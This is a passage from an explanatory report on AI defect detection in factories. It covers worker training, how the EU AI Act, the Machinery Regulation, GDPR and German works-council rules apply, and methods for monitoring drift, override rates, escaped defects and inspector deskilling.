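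The complaints in the diaries are more useful. One worker struggled to trust systems that were sometimes unreliable. An operations manager said that when the tools fell short, "We feel like we're the problem." Both complaints suggest that training should cover the detector's known failures, with examples from the worker's own line. An operator at Silverline who has seen ten white hoods with false alarms will know that the icons confuse the detector and that she has not misjudged the hoods.

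In Accenture's internal 2025 survey of 552 factory leaders, 72% called helping workers adapt a priority for the next five to seven years, but 49% said retraining them took too much effort. Training at the workstation with parts from current production costs less than a course elsewhere, and the plant can measure its effect by the errors workers make afterwards.

### European law

Most duties in the EU's AI Act of 2024 apply only to high-risk systems. A factory system can be high-risk because it is a safety component of certain regulated products or because it manages workers. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, narrowed the safety-component group and postponed the duties for both groups. It came into force on 27 July 2026.

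| System | Likely position under the AI Act |
|---|---|
| Detector for misprinted logos | Not high-risk: quality control with no bearing on safety |
| Detector for cracks in brake parts | Unclear: a missed crack could endanger people |
| Camera that stops a robot when someone approaches | Can be high-risk; the detailed requirements will come from machinery law |
| Program that assigns shifts according to inspectors' error rates | High-risk: worker management |

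The amended Act excludes systems used solely for aspects of quality control that do not concern safety. The exclusion does not apply if a failure would endanger health and safety, so the brake detector is a difficult case. Even a safety component is high-risk only if it belongs to a product that the Act lists and that needs a third-party assessment, and an inspection camera is not part of the car. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) offer non-binding help with such questions, which only the EU's Court of Justice can settle.

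#### Machines

The EU's Machinery Regulation replaces the Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027. In *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), EUROGIP, a French organisation concerned with occupational risks, gives anti-collision devices and vision systems that detect people as examples of AI that affects a machine's safety. The Omnibus exempts machinery from most of the AI Act and instructs the Commission to write equivalent requirements into the Machinery Regulation. These must apply by 2 August 2028. EUROGIP points out that the level of protection will depend on what the Commission writes.

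The European Union requires the new machinery rules to reflect parts of the AI Act, including human oversight but not Article 26, which obliges employers to inform workers. People who share a cell with an AI-controlled robot will therefore depend on workplace safety law and national consultation rights for that information.

#### Oversight and information

Article 14 requires suppliers of systems that remain fully under the Act to design them so that people can interpret the output, disregard or reverse it, stop the system, and stay aware of their own tendency to rely on it too much. Article 26 requires employers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Giving an inspector an override button but no time to use it would be unlikely to meet this requirement. Employers must also inform affected workers and their representatives before using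 the system.

These duties start on 2 December 2027 for systems that manage workers and on 2 August 2028 for safety components. They apply to a system already in use by then only if its design changes significantly afterwards, so a plant that regularly retrains its model should ask its supplier whether retraining counts as such a change. Employers must also take measures to support their staff's AI literacy, whichever AI system they use, including the logo detector. The Omnibus weakened this duty, so employers no longer have to ensure a sufficient level of knowledge.

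#### When a correction log becomes a rating

The AI Act's high-risk list includes AI intended to allocate tasks according to individual behaviour or to monitor and evaluate workers' performance (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *AI Act Documents*). According to the European Commission's *Employment* page, a scheduler that ranks workers by punctuality and ratings, then gives the highest-ranked the most important shifts, is high-risk. A program that tracks parcels and reports labelling mistakes to the employee in charge is not, because any monitoring of workers is incidental.

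A log that helps engineers fix a detector resembles the parcel program. If the plant adds a function that scores each inspector by her overrides and uses the score to assign shifts, the system resembles the scheduler, although the cameras and the defect model are the same. The plant may then also take on the supplier's legal role, because a company that gives an AI system a new, high-risk purpose counts as its provider. The plant would have to produce the technical documentation and the conformity assessment itself. Under European Union law, the original supplier normally has to help unless it clearly ruled out high-risk uses.

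Some tools used in employment can be exempt from the high-risk rules if they perform only a narrow task. *Draft Commission Guidelines on High-Risk AI*, an article by the law firm Faegre Drinker, notes that the exemption does not apply to systems that profile people, for instance by automatically evaluating their performance at work. A manager who averages override rates in a spreadsheet may not be using an AI system, but other laws still apply.

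Under the General Data Protection Regulation, a log with worker codes contains personal data as long as the employer can match the codes to people. The employer has to tell workers what it collects and why, and may not simply reuse data collected to improve a detector to evaluate the workers who supplied it. Heart-rate data from a worker's digital twin can reveal information about health, so collecting and using it needs stronger justification. Consent is rarely a sound basis for collecting or using any of this data, because few employees feel free to refuse their employer.

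#### Works councils in Germany

In Germany, an elected works council has a say in the introduction of technology that monitors employees' behaviour or performance (section 87 of the Works Constitution Act). The Federal Labour Court applies this to any technology capable of such monitoring, whatever the employer intends. A correction log that records who overruled the AI could be used to monitor employees, as could silent running if it compares individual inspectors with the detector. The plant therefore needs an agreement with the works council before the first stage. If the two sides cannot agree, a conciliation board decides.

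The employer must also inform the council in good time about planned uses of AI, and the council can call in an expert to assess them at the employer's expense. A useful agreement would state who can match codes to names and when the plant deletes them, and it would prohibit using the log for appraisals. Such terms also make the log more accurate, because inspectors who fear being rated have a reason to agree with the AI.

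### Monitoring

#### Drift

Engineers can detect many kinds of drift without new labels by comparing the AI's current scores with those from an earlier period. A common measure is the population stability index:

$$\text{PSI}=\sum_b (a_b-e_b)\,\ln\frac{a_b}{e_b}$$

Here e_b is the share of parts that used to fall in score band b, and a_b is the share now. By a common rule of thumb, an index below 0.1 means the scores are stable. Suppose 90% of parts used to have low scores, 8% medium scores and 2% high scores, and the shares are now 80%, 14% and 6%. The index is only 0.09, although the number of high scores has tripled from 100 to 300 in a shift of 5,000 parts. The plant should therefore watch the share of parts in each band as well as the index.

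A change in scores may come from the product or from the camera. To find out which, an operator can send the same ten reference parts, some good and some defective, past the camera at the start of every shift. If their scores have changed, staff should check the lens and lamps before retraining the model. Neither check reveals a new kind of defect that the model scores as normal, so the plant still needs the audit sample.

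#### Override rates by shift

Some variation between shifts is chance. If workers normally overrule a share p of alarms, a shift with n alarms should nearly always fall within

$$p\pm 3\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

With p = 30% and 100 alarms, the range is about 16% to 44%. If a shift's figure falls outside this range, someone should retest a sample of both the alarms the shift accepted and those it overruled. If only one inspector works at night, the night shift's figure describes her alone and needs the same protection as an individual record.

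#### Escaped defects

Customer complaints are the most convincing evidence of missed defects, but they are also the slowest to arrive. If complaints take 90 days and the plant makes 10,000 products a day, it will have made 900,000 more by the time the first one arrives. Each complaint should be traceable to the production date and the model version in use at the time, because engineers may have replaced that version since.

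Even a small number of complaints can point to a problem. A plant that usually gets five complaints per 100,000 products would get 12 or more by chance less than 1% of the time. If that happens with the first 100,000 products after a change to the model, the plant should return to the previous stage while it investigates. A low number is weaker evidence that the change was safe, since many customers throw a faulty product away without complaining.

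#### Loss of inspection skill

Inspectors who judge only the cases that the AI refers to them get less practice with everything else. Some of the best evidence of skill loss comes from medicine. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres before and after the centres began using AI for some examinations. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of the colonoscopies before the change and 22.4% after it. The study was observational, so a change in patients or workload could explain part of the fall.

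A plant can check how well its inspectors find defects on their own by having them judge some parts without the AI each week, including 20 with known defects. After five weeks, each inspector has judged 100 defective parts. A fall from 90 found to 87 could easily be chance, but a fall to 75 is unlikely to be. The plant should give the results only to the inspector, along with the parts she missed. This keeps the exercise close to a training tool that gives feedback only to the employee, which the European Commission places outside the high-risk category.

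The plant will need these skills whenever it has to move back a stage. A station that has gone from three operators to one, as at Silverline, may need three again when the detector fails. The plant should know who the other two would be. It should also occasionally run the line for an hour without the AI to see how many parts the operators can inspect and how many known defects they miss.
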